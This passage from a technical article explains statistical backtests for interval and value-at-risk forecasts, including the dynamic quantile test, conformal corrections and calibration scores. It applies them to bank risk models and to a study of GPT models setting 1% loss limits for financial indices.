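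Mₜ − p = β₀ + β₁(Mₜ₋₁ − p) + β₂(Mₜ₋₂ − p) + β₃(Mₜ₋₃ − p) + β₄(Mₜ₋₄ − p) + β₅Vₜ + uₜ

Here uₜ is the part that the regression cannot predict. If the limits are right, Mₜ − p averages zero whatever came before, so all six coefficients should be zero. A nonzero constant β₀ indicates a wrong overall miss rate, nonzero values of β₁ to β₄ indicate clustering over the last four periods, and a nonzero β₅ indicates a link between misses and the size of the limit.

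The test statistic is

DQ = β̂′X′Xβ̂ / [p(1 − p)]

where β̂ is the list of estimated coefficients and X is a table with one row of predictor values for each forecast. The numerator is the sum of the squared predictions from the regression, and the denominator is the variance of a single result when the miss rate is right. The statistic is therefore large when the regression predicts misses better than luck would explain. With six coefficients it has six degrees of freedom, and the 5% cutoff is 12.59.

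For a two-sided interval, an evaluator can replace the limit with the interval's width. If a language model misses more often when it gives narrow ranges, β₅ will be negative, and the test can detect this even when the misses are scattered evenly over time. The regression can also include other information, such as the subject of a question or the time of day. In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) studied returns within the trading day on futures for the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. They found that Christoffersen's original Markov-chain test is inappropriate when volatility rises and falls on a regular schedule, and considered a regression-based test and a modified version of Christoffersen's test instead.

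Only the regression test distinguishes between two sets of 99% limits for the S&P 500. Alswaidan and colleagues built both sets from models that divide market conditions into hidden states, one with three states and the other with 18. Each set had nine misses in 572 days and a joint statistic of 3.98, below the 5.99 cutoff. The dynamic quantile statistic was 12.29 for the three-state limits, which just passed, and 15.46 for the 18-state limits, which failed. The limits with six misses, which came from a forecasting method in Engle and Manganelli's own paper, also failed, with a p-value of 0.01.

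Alswaidan and colleagues attribute the extra rejections to the regression test's higher power. That is plausible, but they did not simulate how often this test gives false alarms with so few misses. The chi-squared cutoff is least reliable when misses are few, so these rejections are weaker evidence than the same p-values would be with more misses.

### How much clustering the tests can find

Alswaidan and colleagues simulated Christoffersen's tests. They generated 5,000 artificial records of 572 forecasts for each setting, with the correct overall miss rate but varying amounts of clustering. They measured clustering as the chance of a miss after a miss minus the chance of a miss after a hit, so zero means independence. For each level of clustering, the table gives the chance of a miss right after another one and how often the joint test rejected.

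| Clustering | Chance of a miss after a miss, 95% limits | Joint test rejects, 95% limits | Chance of a miss after a miss, 99% limits | Joint test rejects, 99% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.1% | 1% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 15.3% | 6% | 11.4% |
| 0.10 | 15% | 39.0% | 11% | 22.1% |
| 0.20 | 24% | 83.9% | 21% | 42.6% |
| 0.30 | 34% | 97.9% | 31% | 62.8% |
| 0.50 | 53% | 100.0% | 51% | 81.5% |

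At a clustering of 0.20, a miss of the 95% limits is about five times as likely after another miss as it is overall, and the joint test usually detects this. A miss of the 99% limits is about 21 times as likely after another miss, but the test detects this less than half the time. At 99%, the test reaches 80% power only when a miss is followed by another about half the time. The test is weaker at 99% because there are fewer misses, an average of 5.7 compared with 28.6 at 95%. Passing the test at 99% is therefore weak evidence that misses are independent, even after more than two years of daily forecasts.

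For petrol-price intervals, 200 weeks at 90% give 20 misses on average, so the test's power probably lies between the values in the two columns. A model that gave 90% intervals on only 50 questions would have about five misses, and the test would detect only severe clustering.

When misses were not clustered, every false-alarm rate in the simulation was below 5%, so the 15% rate for exactly 20 misses in 200 forecasts does not apply to every record. An evaluator can run a similar simulation to find the rate for any planned number of forecasts.

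In the simulation, clustering also distorted Kupiec's test, whose cutoff assumes that misses are independent. The overall miss rate was correct in every setting, so the test should have rejected about 5% of records. For the 95% limits, it rejected 9.4% at a clustering of 0.20 and 24.3% at 0.50. A record can therefore fail Kupiec's test because its misses cluster, even when the underlying miss rate is correct.

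All these records came from a Markov chain, which produces exactly the kind of dependence that Christoffersen's test is designed to detect. Real clusters may have gaps, like those in the fourth petrol-price record, and the test will then have less power than the table suggests. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warned supervisors that the tests available to them, including the interval-forecast method, often had low power and could pass inaccurate models.

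A test can gain power by using more than hits and misses. Hit-or-miss tests treat a price just inside an interval the same as one in the middle, although a series of near misses also suggests trouble. Gordy and McNeil test where each outcome falls in its forecast distribution, a figure US banks have had to report for every trading day since a 2013 rule change. To look for a slow response to volatility, they use |2P − 1| to measure how far each position P is from the middle. This value is near 1 for an extreme gain or loss and near 0 for an ordinary day, so turbulent periods produce runs of high values even when gains and losses alternate. An evaluator can use this approach on a language model only if the model gives a full distribution, or at least several quantiles, rather than a single range.

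### Clustered misses at banks

In *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) studied the limits that large US banks used over a period that included the market turmoil of 1998. According to Gordy and McNeil's summary, the limits were too cautious overall, with fewer misses than a 99% limit should produce. Yet simple statistical models of each bank's daily profits and losses gave better forecasts than the banks' own elaborate systems. Berkowitz and O'Brien also found that the misses tended to cluster, a pattern that counting misses would not reveal. The clustering suggested that the banks' models had trouble forecasting changes in volatility.

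A later study, O'Brien and Szerszen (2017), examined five large US banks from 2001 to 2014, a period that included a much more severe crisis. Gordy and McNeil report that in the calm years, 2001 to 2006 and 2010 to 2014, coverage tests rejected all five banks' limits as too cautious. In the crisis of 2007 to 2009, the tests rejected all five as not cautious enough, and the misses at four of the five banks failed the independence test. A single coverage figure for all 14 years would have averaged the two errors.

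Gordy and McNeil consider this pattern consistent with a failure to model changing volatility, which the banks' usual method helps explain. Most large banks have relied on some form of historical simulation, which applies past market movements to today's portfolio and sets the limit from the resulting distribution of gains and losses. If the past movements come mostly from calm months, the limit stays low when a crisis begins, and losses exceed it repeatedly until the data include enough turbulent days. Some banks correct for this by rescaling past movements using volatility estimates.

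Better models reduce the problem but do not always remove it. Bo and Xiao (2022), in *Dynamic Risk Measurement by EVT Based on Stochastic Volatility Models via MCMC*, compared limits for the S&P 500 and found that those based on a more detailed model of volatility performed best. But they describe all their models as overstretched when misses cluster, and call for more work on extreme episodes like March 2020.

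### Interest-rate intervals with the right coverage

Misses can also cluster in economic forecasts with accurate overall coverage. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović, 2025) forecasts US output growth, inflation, the federal funds rate (the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight) and a measure of corporate borrowing costs. Its models predict each variable from recent values of all four and allow the relationships to change over time. The paper tests 68% intervals on quarterly data from 1980 to mid-2013.

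One model, which used the previous five quarters of data, gave one-quarter-ahead intervals for the federal funds rate that covered 66% of outcomes, close to the intended 68%. But its independence statistic was 7.60, nearly twice the cutoff for rejecting independence. The table shows the results for all six models of the federal funds rate at this horizon. "Standard" is the usual type, in which each relationship changes separately. In the other two types, a few common factors drive the changes.

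| Model | Quarters of past data | Coverage (promised 68%) | Independence statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Grouped factors | 2 | 71% | 2.48 |
| Common factors | 2 | 73% | 9.13 |
| Standard | 5 | 80% | 1.27 |
| Grouped factors | 5 | 66% | 7.60 |
| Common factors | 5 | 61% | 13.33 |

Three of the six sets of interest-rate intervals fail the independence test, so Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues are right that these intervals "often fail" it, but this isn't true of such models in general. The standard model with two quarters of data has coverage very close to the intended level and shows no sign of clustering. With five quarters, its coverage is 80%, well above the intended level, but it still passes because the test doesn't measure the average miss rate.

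The paper's coverage statistics need more caution because they don't match its coverage rates. For the grouped-factor model with 66% coverage, it reports a coverage statistic of 18.88. With a nominal rate of 68% and about 134 quarters, Kupiec's formula gives only about 0.2. Using the wrong nominal rate in the calculation could explain the difference. That error would also distort the joint statistics, which include the coverage statistic, but not the independence statistics, which don't use the nominal rate.

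The paper also reports independence statistics for forecasts made eight quarters ahead, which range from 30 to 58 for the interest rate. These are much less informative. When a forecaster issues an interval every quarter for a date two years away, seven more intervals follow before the first outcome is known. One unexpected rise in interest rates can then make several of them miss, even if each was as good as the available information allowed. Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues note that well-calibrated forecasts made h quarters ahead can have misses that are correlated up to h − 1 quarters apart. Christoffersen's basic test doesn't allow for this, so at long horizons it can reject well-calibrated forecasts.

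## What the tests detect that calibration measures miss, and the reverse

The two petrol-price models that each missed 20 times in 200 weeks differ only in when they missed. Standard calibration measures cannot distinguish the two models, because they don't depend on the order of the forecasts. But these measures do detect other faults, including some that the backtests don't.

### The usual measures

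Average coverage error is the gap between the observed share of hits and the nominal level:

coverage error = | hits / n − (1 − p) |

As before, p is the promised miss rate. Both petrol-price models have a coverage error of zero.

An evaluator who asks for ranges at several nominal levels can plot the observed coverage at each level against the promised one. The resulting reliability curve follows the diagonal for a calibrated model and lies below it for an overconfident one. Expected calibration error summarizes the curve as the average gap over the K levels, where cₖ is a nominal level and Cₖ the coverage observed at that level:

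ECE = (1/K) × Σ | Cₖ − cₖ |

If a model's 50%, 80% and 90% ranges cover 45%, 70% and 78% of outcomes, the gaps are 5, 10 and 12 percentage points and the error is 9 points. (The name more often refers to a measure for single answers, which groups them by stated confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group.)

Opposite errors can cancel out at a given confidence level. If a model's 90% ranges contain the true value for every history question and 80% of economics questions, the model looks perfectly calibrated on an even mix of the two subjects but overconfident on a test with more economics. Matta, Naphade and Zou make a similar complaint about calibration as a measure of models' confidence in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time, and that common ways of reducing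 calibration error did not remove these contradictions.

The interval score also takes account of width. For a range from l to u and an outcome y, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/p) × (distance from y to the nearest bound, if y is outside)

At 90%, the multiplier 2/p is 20. Raising the upper bound by a penny always adds a penny of width, and it saves 20 pence whenever the price ends up above the bound. This is worth doing if the chance of such a price is more than 5%, so the best bounds are the 5% and 95% quantiles. This property makes the score proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a proper score as one that gives forecasters their best expected result when they report what they actually believe. The interval score assumes that misses are split equally between the two sides, which a prompt that says only "90%" does not require.

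The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, rates a whole forecast distribution. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to values up to x, then

CRPS = ∫ [ F(x) − 1(x ≥ y) ]² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. The score is zero only for a forecast that put all its probability on the right value. For a forecast consisting of one number, it equals the distance between that number and the outcome.

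The last common tool is a histogram of the percentile at which each outcome falls in its forecast distribution, the same percentiles that Gordy and McNeil use. If the distributions are right, each tenth of the scale should contain about a tenth of the outcomes. Tall bars at both ends show that the distributions are too narrow, and a tall bar at one end shows bias.

Shuffling the forecasts, each with its own outcome, doesn't change coverage, the interval score, the CRPS, expected calibration error or the histogram. The first three are averages of one number per forecast, expected calibration error combines several such averages, and the histogram is a set of counts. Suppose every range from the two petrol-price models is 8 pence wide and every miss is by 2 pence. A hit then scores 8 and a miss scores 8 + 20 × 2 = 48, so both models average 12. If their forecast distributions have the same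 shape and their outcomes fall at the same set of positions within those distributions, the CRPS and the histogram are also the same for both. Only the independence statistic differs, at practically zero for one model and 71.5 for the other.

### Useless ranges that pass the tests

A forecaster who knows nothing about petrol prices can pass Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests as often as a perfectly calibrated one. Each week, the forecaster draws a random whole number from one to ten. If it is ten, the forecaster gives an impossible range, such as one with only negative prices. Otherwise, the range is minus infinity to plus infinity. Every week therefore has a 10% chance of a miss, regardless of what happened in earlier weeks. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same construction as an example of a procedure that has exact coverage but provides no information.

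Other versions of the trick follow a fixed pattern, and the independence test catches two of these three:

- *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" that spreads infinite and empty ranges evenly over a fixed cycle. With nine infinite ranges and then an empty one, 200 forecasts have exactly 20 misses, none of them adjacent. The independence statistic is 4.24, just above the cutoff of 3.84.
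- *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm that gives the widest possible range for the first 90% of the forecasts and a range of zero width for the rest. Its coverage is almost exactly right, but with all 20 misses at the end the independence statistic is 117.
- Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, suggest 99 extremely high value-at-risk limits followed by one extremely low one. A year of these contains at most three misses, and the independence statistic stays below 0.1, so the pattern passes.

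The interval score detects all of these, because a single infinite range makes the average score infinite. Finite versions also score badly. If petrol costs 140 pence and the forecaster gives "0 to 1,000" nine times in ten and "0 to 1" otherwise, the average score is about 1,178, compared with 12 for the two petrol-price models.

The random forecaster passes the tests but lacks conditional coverage. It sees the draw before issuing the range, and given the draw, the chance of a miss is either zero or 100%. Christoffersen's tests cannot detect this because they use only past misses. Engle and Manganelli's regression can if its predictors include the width of the range, because the narrow ranges in the finite version always miss. A forecaster who chose at random between "0 to 1,000" and "1,000 to 2,000" would still pass, because both ranges have the same width, and the evaluator would have to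 add the range's position as a predictor.

Scores also reflect the size of a miss, whereas the hit-or-miss tests count all misses equally. With the 8-pence ranges above, a miss by a tenth of a penny scores 10 and a miss by 50 pence scores 1,008. This is a problem when questions use different units, because in a plain average one badly missed population in the millions will outweigh many petrol prices. Epstein and colleagues avoid this by scoring answers as powers of ten. On their scale, missing the range by a factor of ten adds 20 points at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level, whatever the question's units.

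### Widening ranges by a fixed amount

If a model's ranges are too narrow, the obvious remedy is to widen them. Split-conformal correction uses past errors to decide by how much. Epstein and colleagues apply it to language models' ranges as follows:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, and the model's range for each.
2. Give each question an error: the larger of l − y and y − u. For a miss, this is the distance outside the range. For a hit, it is negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer bound.
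3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in place k, where k is (1 − p)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Move both bounds of every new range outward by q, or inward if q is negative.

With 99 past questions and 90% ranges, k is 90. Suppose 30 of the 99 outcomes fell outside their ranges, and the 90th error in the sorted list is 4 pence. A new range of 136 to 144 pence then becomes 132 to 148 pence.

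The correction works if the past questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The error on the new question is then equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked by size. It has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, in which case the widened range contains the answer. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, but it fails if the past questions come from calm months and the new one from a crisis.

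The guarantee also applies only to the average over all questions, not to each kind of question. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every particular input, whatever the data are like, must return infinitely long ranges at least 90% of the time. (The proof assumes that no single input has a positive probability of coming up.) Without further assumptions, such a method is no more informative than the forecaster with the random draw.

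Widening every range by a fixed amount can make a model pass the coverage test without removing clusters of misses. Suppose a third petrol model misses 40 times in 200 weeks. Twenty misses are scattered and smaller than 2 pence, and the other twenty come in four runs of five weeks and are larger than 5 pence. The model's Kupiec statistic is 17.8, so it clearly fails the coverage test. Widening every range by 2 pence at each end removes the scattered misses, and the statistic falls to zero. The four runs remain, and the independence statistic is now 71.5.

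Something similar happens with real value-at-risk limits. In *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, Schmitt (2026) added conformal buffers, recalculated every day, to 99% limits for a broad index of US shares and tested them on 1,751 trading days from 2018 to 2024. The table shows a version that gives recent errors more weight, applied to two sets of limits. One set comes from historical simulation, which responds slowly to turbulence, and the other from a model that tracks volatility.

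| Underlying limits | Buffer | Miss rate (promised 1%) | Average limit, share of portfolio | Kupiec's test | Dynamic quantile test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | None | 1.83% | 3.41% | Fails | Fails |
| Historical simulation | Time-weighted | 0.86% | 4.93% | Passes | Fails |
| Volatility model | None | 1.94% | 2.60% | Fails | Fails |
| Volatility model | Time-weighted | 0.86% | 3.25% | Passes | Passes |

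The buffer made the historical-simulation limits 45% larger on average, but they still failed the dynamic quantile test. They also failed with each of the five other buffers in the study. According to Schmitt, the misses cluster because the underlying limits do not adapt, and "an additive buffer cannot undo that".

A miss rate of 0.86% means only 15 misses, too few for the test's cutoff to be very reliable. The 97.5% limits have about three times as many misses, and their results support the explanation for historical simulation, which failed on 16 other portfolios with every buffer. The results are less favorable to the volatility model, whose 97.5% limits on the main index passed with only one of the six buffers.

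### Adjusting the width after every miss

A forecaster can also change the correction as results come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the promised miss rate p in the conformal calculation with a working rate pₜ, which they update after every outcome:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + γ(p − Mₜ)

As before, Mₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The step size γ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005, so with a promised rate of 10%, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05, which means nine hits cancel one miss. A lower working rate selects a larger past error, which widens the range.

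This rule guarantees the right miss rate in the long run without any assumption about the data. If the working rate falls below zero, the method returns a limitless range, which cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above 100%, the range is empty and must miss, which brings the rate down. Since the working rate can never drift far, the steps down for misses must nearly balance the steps up for hits. After T forecasts starting from p₁,

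| miss rate − p | ≤ ( max(p₁, 1 − p₁) + γ ) / (Tγ)

For 200 weeks with γ = 0.005 and p₁ = 0.10, the right-hand side is 0.905. This guarantees only that the miss rate is within 90.5 percentage points of 10%, which is true of any miss rate. After 10,000 forecasts the margin is 1.8 points. Increasing γ to 0.05 reduces the margin for 200 weeks to 9.5 points, but then three misses in a row push the working rate from 10% to below zero and make the next range infinitely wide.

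This is a worst case, and the method did much better on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over moving two-year windows. For four stocks, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae around the 2008 crisis, the coverage of fixed conformal ranges strayed far from 90%. The coverage of the adaptive ranges stayed as close to 90% as it would have if misses were independent. However, a two-year window is too long to show whether misses came in short runs.

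Adaptive ranges are still prone to such runs because they widen only after misses. With γ = 0.005, five consecutive misses lower the working rate only from 10% to 7.75%. With the adaptive method, the historical-simulation limits in Schmitt's study had a miss rate of 1.48%, which passed Kupiec's test, but the rate was 2.29% in the most volatile fifth of days. The time-weighted buffer had a miss rate of 1.14% on those days, but its limits were larger. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves more generally that, when updates use a fixed step, the chance that the next range will contain the outcome keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 100% and zero, even as the long-run average settles at the promised level.

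Later versions are designed to adapt faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how quickly conditions change. But in Schmitt's test, this method missed too often at the 99% level and failed Kupiec's test with all three kinds of underlying limit. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates past errors as new data arrive, but keeps the update rule above, so it has the same long-run guarantee.

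### Why not rely on a proper score?

One could argue that independence tests are unnecessary because a proper score already penalizes ranges that fail to adapt. For example, suppose weekly changes in the petrol price follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 penny in four-fifths of weeks and 4 pence in the rest. A forecaster who knows which kind of week is coming and uses the correct 5% and 95% quantiles has an average interval score of 6.6. Another forecaster always gives last week's price plus or minus 2.82 pence. These ranges cover 90% of outcomes overall, but 99.5% in calm weeks and only 52% in turbulent ones. Their average score is 10.2, which is 54% worse.

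The score detects the failure without using the order of the weeks, because it compares each range with its own outcome. It would still be 10.2 if the calm and turbulent weeks came in random order and the misses formed no runs.

An average score of 10.2 means little by itself, because a perfect forecaster would have the same average if the standard deviation were 2.47 pence every week. To recognize 10.2 as a bad score, an evaluator has to know that 6.6 was possible. The evaluator doesn't need to know the best possible score to judge a count of misses. *Elicitability and backtesting* (Nolde and Ziegel, 2016) points out that if one-step-ahead forecasts are right, the count follows the binomial distribution under practically no assumptions about the data. Kupiec's test can therefore use the same cutoff for petrol prices and populations.

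A score can be used to judge a model if there is another forecaster to compare it with. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) proposes that supervisors compare a bank's model with a standard procedure. They subtract the standard procedure's average score from the model's and divide by the standard error of the difference. If the result is below −1.645, the model is significantly better and is in the green zone. If it is above 1.645, the model is significantly worse and is in the red zone. Anything between is yellow. A bank required to reach the green zone has to show that its model is better, whereas in an ordinary backtest the supervisor has to show that the model is wrong.

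For a language model, the rival could be a simple rule such as last week's price plus or minus a fixed amount. The model could beat this rule even if both were overconfident, so a coverage test is still needed to check whether the model's "90%" ranges cover 90% of outcomes.

### Forecasters who ignore what they could have known

Another criticism of the tests is that a forecaster can pass them by being right given the information it used, however little that was. Fissler and colleagues illustrate this with outcomes that are the sum of two independent normal quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1. An informed forecaster sees the first quantity in advance, and an uninformed one knows only the overall distribution. The informed forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.29 wide and the uninformed forecaster's are 4.65 wide. Both sets of intervals have exactly the right coverage and independent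 misses.

Fissler and colleagues simulated 250 limits at 99%, as in a bank's annual backtest. The informed forecaster landed in the Basel green zone 89% of the time. The uninformed forecaster has the same chance, because its misses are just as rare and independent. Comparing the forecasters' scores does distinguish them, and this comparison put the informed forecaster in the green zone 88% of the time.

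Holzmann and Eulert prove that this advantage is general. If two forecasters both make the best use of their information, one who knows everything the other does and more has a better expected score, unless the extra information never changes the forecast. In their simulated market, knowing past returns improved the average score of 99% limits one day ahead by 31%. For limits 66 days ahead, the improvement was 2% and not statistically significant.

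Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, separates the two things that a score combines:

expected score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the same, correct overall distribution. Resolution is how much the information in the forecasts could improve that score, and miscalibration is how much systematic mistakes worsen it. Christoffersen's test checks for only some kinds of miscalibration, so Pohle recommends the interval score as the main measure and the test as a supplement.

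Kupiec's test and the interval score can disagree about which forecaster is better. Pohle also considers a forecaster who sees the first quantity with random error but treats it as exact. If the error has a variance of 0.5, this forecaster's 90% intervals cover only 82% of outcomes and would usually fail Kupiec's test over 200 forecasts. Yet their expected interval score is 5.3, better than the uninformed forecaster's 5.8. The overconfident forecaster is therefore the better choice, ideally with the intervals widened, though someone who must rely on the stated 90% coverage and can't correct it may reasonably prefer the uninformed one.

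A regression test can partly address the criticism. If an evaluator adds the price of crude oil to the predictors and the price helps predict the misses, the forecaster neglected useful information. But this works only for information the evaluator thinks of and can obtain, and Pohle notes that passing the test never rules out some other neglected variable.

In the table below, "with a rival" means that the fault worsens the score, but an evaluator can tell only by comparing the score with another forecaster's.

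| Measure | Wrong overall miss rate | Clustered misses | Random mix of limitless and impossible ranges | Size of misses | Neglected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage error | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Expected calibration error | Yes, at several levels | No | No | No | No |
| Histogram of positions | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Interval score | With a rival | With a rival, if widths fail to adapt | Yes | Yes | With a rival |
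| CRPS | With a rival | With a rival, if distributions fail to adapt | Yes | Yes | With a rival |
| Kupiec's test | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Christoffersen's independence test | No | Yes, if misses are adjacent | No | No | No |
| Dynamic quantile test | Yes | Yes, up to four forecasts apart | Only if the predictors describe the range | No | Only for information among the predictors |

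## Value-at-risk backtests already run on language models

Researchers have already run several of these tests on language models, but only on limits they computed from sampled answers. In *In the Beginning was the Word*, Pele, Bolovăneanu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to set 1% loss limits for nine financial indices, then ran Kupiec's test, Christoffersen's joint test and a version of the Basel traffic lights. The models never stated a limit, so the results don't show how well the models would do if asked for one.

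### From past returns to a loss limit

Pele and colleagues set each day's limit in three steps:

1. They wrote an index's most recent daily returns as a list of short numbers, so that a scaled return of −0.209 became "-21". The list covered the last 30, 45, 60, 90, 120 or 150 days.
2. They had the model continue the list with the next day's return, 1,024 times.
3. They took the 1% quantile of the 1,024 answers as the limit.

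About ten of the answers fall below such a limit, whereas little more than one draw falls beyond each bound of the 50-draw intervals of Requeima and colleagues. Random sampling still changes the true chance of a miss, but typically by only about 0.3 percentage points, so it could raise the chance from 1% to 1.3% but not to 5%.

The indices cover shares, bonds, commodities, clean energy and cryptocurrencies. The data run from October 2021 to March 2024, which left roughly 450 to 860 forecasts per index, depending on the index and the length of the history. A correct 1% limit would have about five to nine misses per index.

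### Results for the nine indices

The table shows the range of miss rates across the nine indices and how many indices passed each test at the 5% level. The last four rows are conventional methods that estimate current volatility from past returns. EWMA gives recent days more weight, and GARCH also lets volatility drift back toward its usual level. The "score-driven" version of EWMA uses a different rule to update its volatility estimate, and the "adaptive" version of GARCH automatically sets how much history it uses.

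| Method | Days of history | Miss rate (promised 1%) | Pass Kupiec's test | Pass the joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 0.50% to 1.54% | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45 | 0% to 0.71% | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 0% to 0.54% | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90 | 0% to 0.38% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 120 | 0% to 0.20% | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 150 | 0% to 0.22% | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | All six lengths | 5.99% to 10.92% | 0 | 0 |
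| GPT-4o | All six lengths | 5.40% to 10.86% | 0 | 0 |
| EWMA, score-driven | 120 | 0.20% to 0.96% | 8 | 9 |
| EWMA | 120 | 0.98% to 2.57% | 8 | 8 |
| GARCH | 120 | 0.78% to 2.35% | 8 | 8 |
| GARCH, adaptive | Varies | 0.57% to 2.08% | 8 | 8 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o failed both tests and landed in the red zone for every index and every length of history. If returns followed a normal distribution, the models' limits would have had to be 45% to 90% larger for losses to exceed them on only 1% of days.

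Pele and colleagues conclude that these two models had trouble with both the frequency and the independence of misses. The joint test can't establish the problem with independence, because the number of misses alone was enough for the models to fail. Even in the mildest case, GPT-4o with 30 days of history on the S&P 500, Kupiec's statistic is about 55, and the joint test rejects anything above 5.99. The paper doesn't report separate independence statistics, which would show whether the misses also clustered.

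GPT-3.5 with 30 days of history did about as well as the best conventional methods. A difference of one index between methods means little when each record contains so few misses. The 30-day version was also the best of six versions. With 90 days or more of history, GPT-3.5 did much worse than most of the conventional methods.

### Why GPT-3.5 came close to 1%

GPT-3.5's good result seems to come from a strong bias toward the left tail, where the losses are, which is how Pele and colleagues explain it. They also measured each model's average error in forecasting the return itself. With 30 days of history, the error was 4.4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and about 1 point for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With 150 days, GPT-3.5's error grew to 6.7 points and its misses almost disappeared.

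Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token. At 1, a model draws tokens with the probabilities it assigns to them, and at 0 it nearly always chooses the most probable one. Pele and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 on the cryptocurrency index, with 45 days of history, and it missed on 0.71% of days at every temperature. At 0, its answers for a given day hardly differ, so the limit is close to the model's usual answer. That answer was apparently so pessimistic that the actual return was almost never lower.

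Pele and colleagues tested only the lower limit, the one that matters to a bank. An upper limit computed from the same answers would probably have failed badly, because ordinary returns would often have exceeded it.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the opposite problem. They forecast returns much more accurately, but their answers were too close together. Temperature accounts for some of this:

| Temperature | GPT-3.5 misses | GPT-4 misses | GPT-4o misses |
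|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71% | 16.41% | 16.88% |
| 0.7 | 0.71% | 6.30% | 7.25% |
| 1 | 0.71% | 4.64% | 6.06% |

Pele and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for their main results, as earlier work on forecasting with language models recommended. They say that temperature did not significantly influence their results, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o did fail the value-at-risk tests at every temperature tested. But GPT-4's miss rate was about a third higher at 0.7 than at 1, so some of its apparent overconfidence came from the choice of temperature.

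Pele and colleagues suggest the rest may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that uses people's ratings to adjust a model's answers. They say this stage tends to make models overconfident and that GPT-3.5 lacked it. They didn't test this explanation, and the models also differed in other ways, including the kind of prompt they received.

### One rejection on the FTSE 100

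With 30 days of history, GPT-3.5 failed the joint test only on the FTSE 100 index of large British companies, where the p-value was 0.010. It missed on 1.54% of days on that index, but it was still in the green zone and passed the Kupiec test with a p-value of 0.227.

The paper doesn't give the miss sequence, so the following counts are reconstructed from its published percentages and p-values. A miss rate of 1.54% fits nine misses in 586 days, which gives a Kupiec statistic of 1.46. The joint p-value fits a record in which two of the nine misses came the day after another miss, either as two separate pairs or as three misses in a row. If the record begins and ends with a hit, the counts for consecutive days are 569 hit-hit, 7 hit-miss, 7 miss-hit and 2 miss-miss. The miss rate is 1.2% after a hit and 22% after a miss. The independence statistic is 7.81, and the joint statistic is 9.27, with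 a p-value of 0.0097.

Counting misses can't reveal this kind of fault, but the evidence for it is very weak because the result depends on when a single miss occurred. If just one miss had immediately followed another, the independence statistic would have been 2.41 and the joint p-value 0.14, which is an easy pass.

If nine misses fall at random among 586 days, two or more will directly follow another miss only about 0.6% of the time. However, Pele and colleagues ran the test on nine indices. Even if every limit were correct, nine independent tests would have about a 9% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.01 or less. One rejection is therefore a reason to collect more data on GPT-3.5's limits for British shares, but it doesn't establish that the misses cluster.

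The FTSE limits had nine misses, and a tenth would also have put them in the yellow zone of the traffic-light test. Pele and colleagues applied this test to the whole period instead of 250 days.

### Low p-values without any misses

With longer histories, GPT-3.5 often had no misses. This happened in 26 of its 54 combinations of index and history, and the joint test rejected all 26 because the limits were too cautious. These rejections come entirely from Kupiec's part of the test, since the paper's own rule sets the independence statistic to zero when there are no misses. Pele and colleagues write that the low p-values for longer histories "suggest a lack of independence", but a record with no misses contains no evidence about whether one miss makes another more likely.

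For example, when GPT-3.5 was given 45 days of S&P 500 history, it had no misses in 559 days, when about 5.6 were expected. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for both Kupiec's test and the joint test, but the joint p-value should be 0.004 because the joint test has two degrees of freedom rather than one. The exact probability that a correct 1% limit would have no misses in 559 days is also 0.004. The same correction applies to the other 25 records, but it changes none of the verdicts.

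All these records fall in the green zone of the traffic-light test, and Pele and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's accuracy on this test as outstanding for every length of history. But a limit set so low that no plausible loss would breach it would also be in the green zone.

### How far the results apply to newer models

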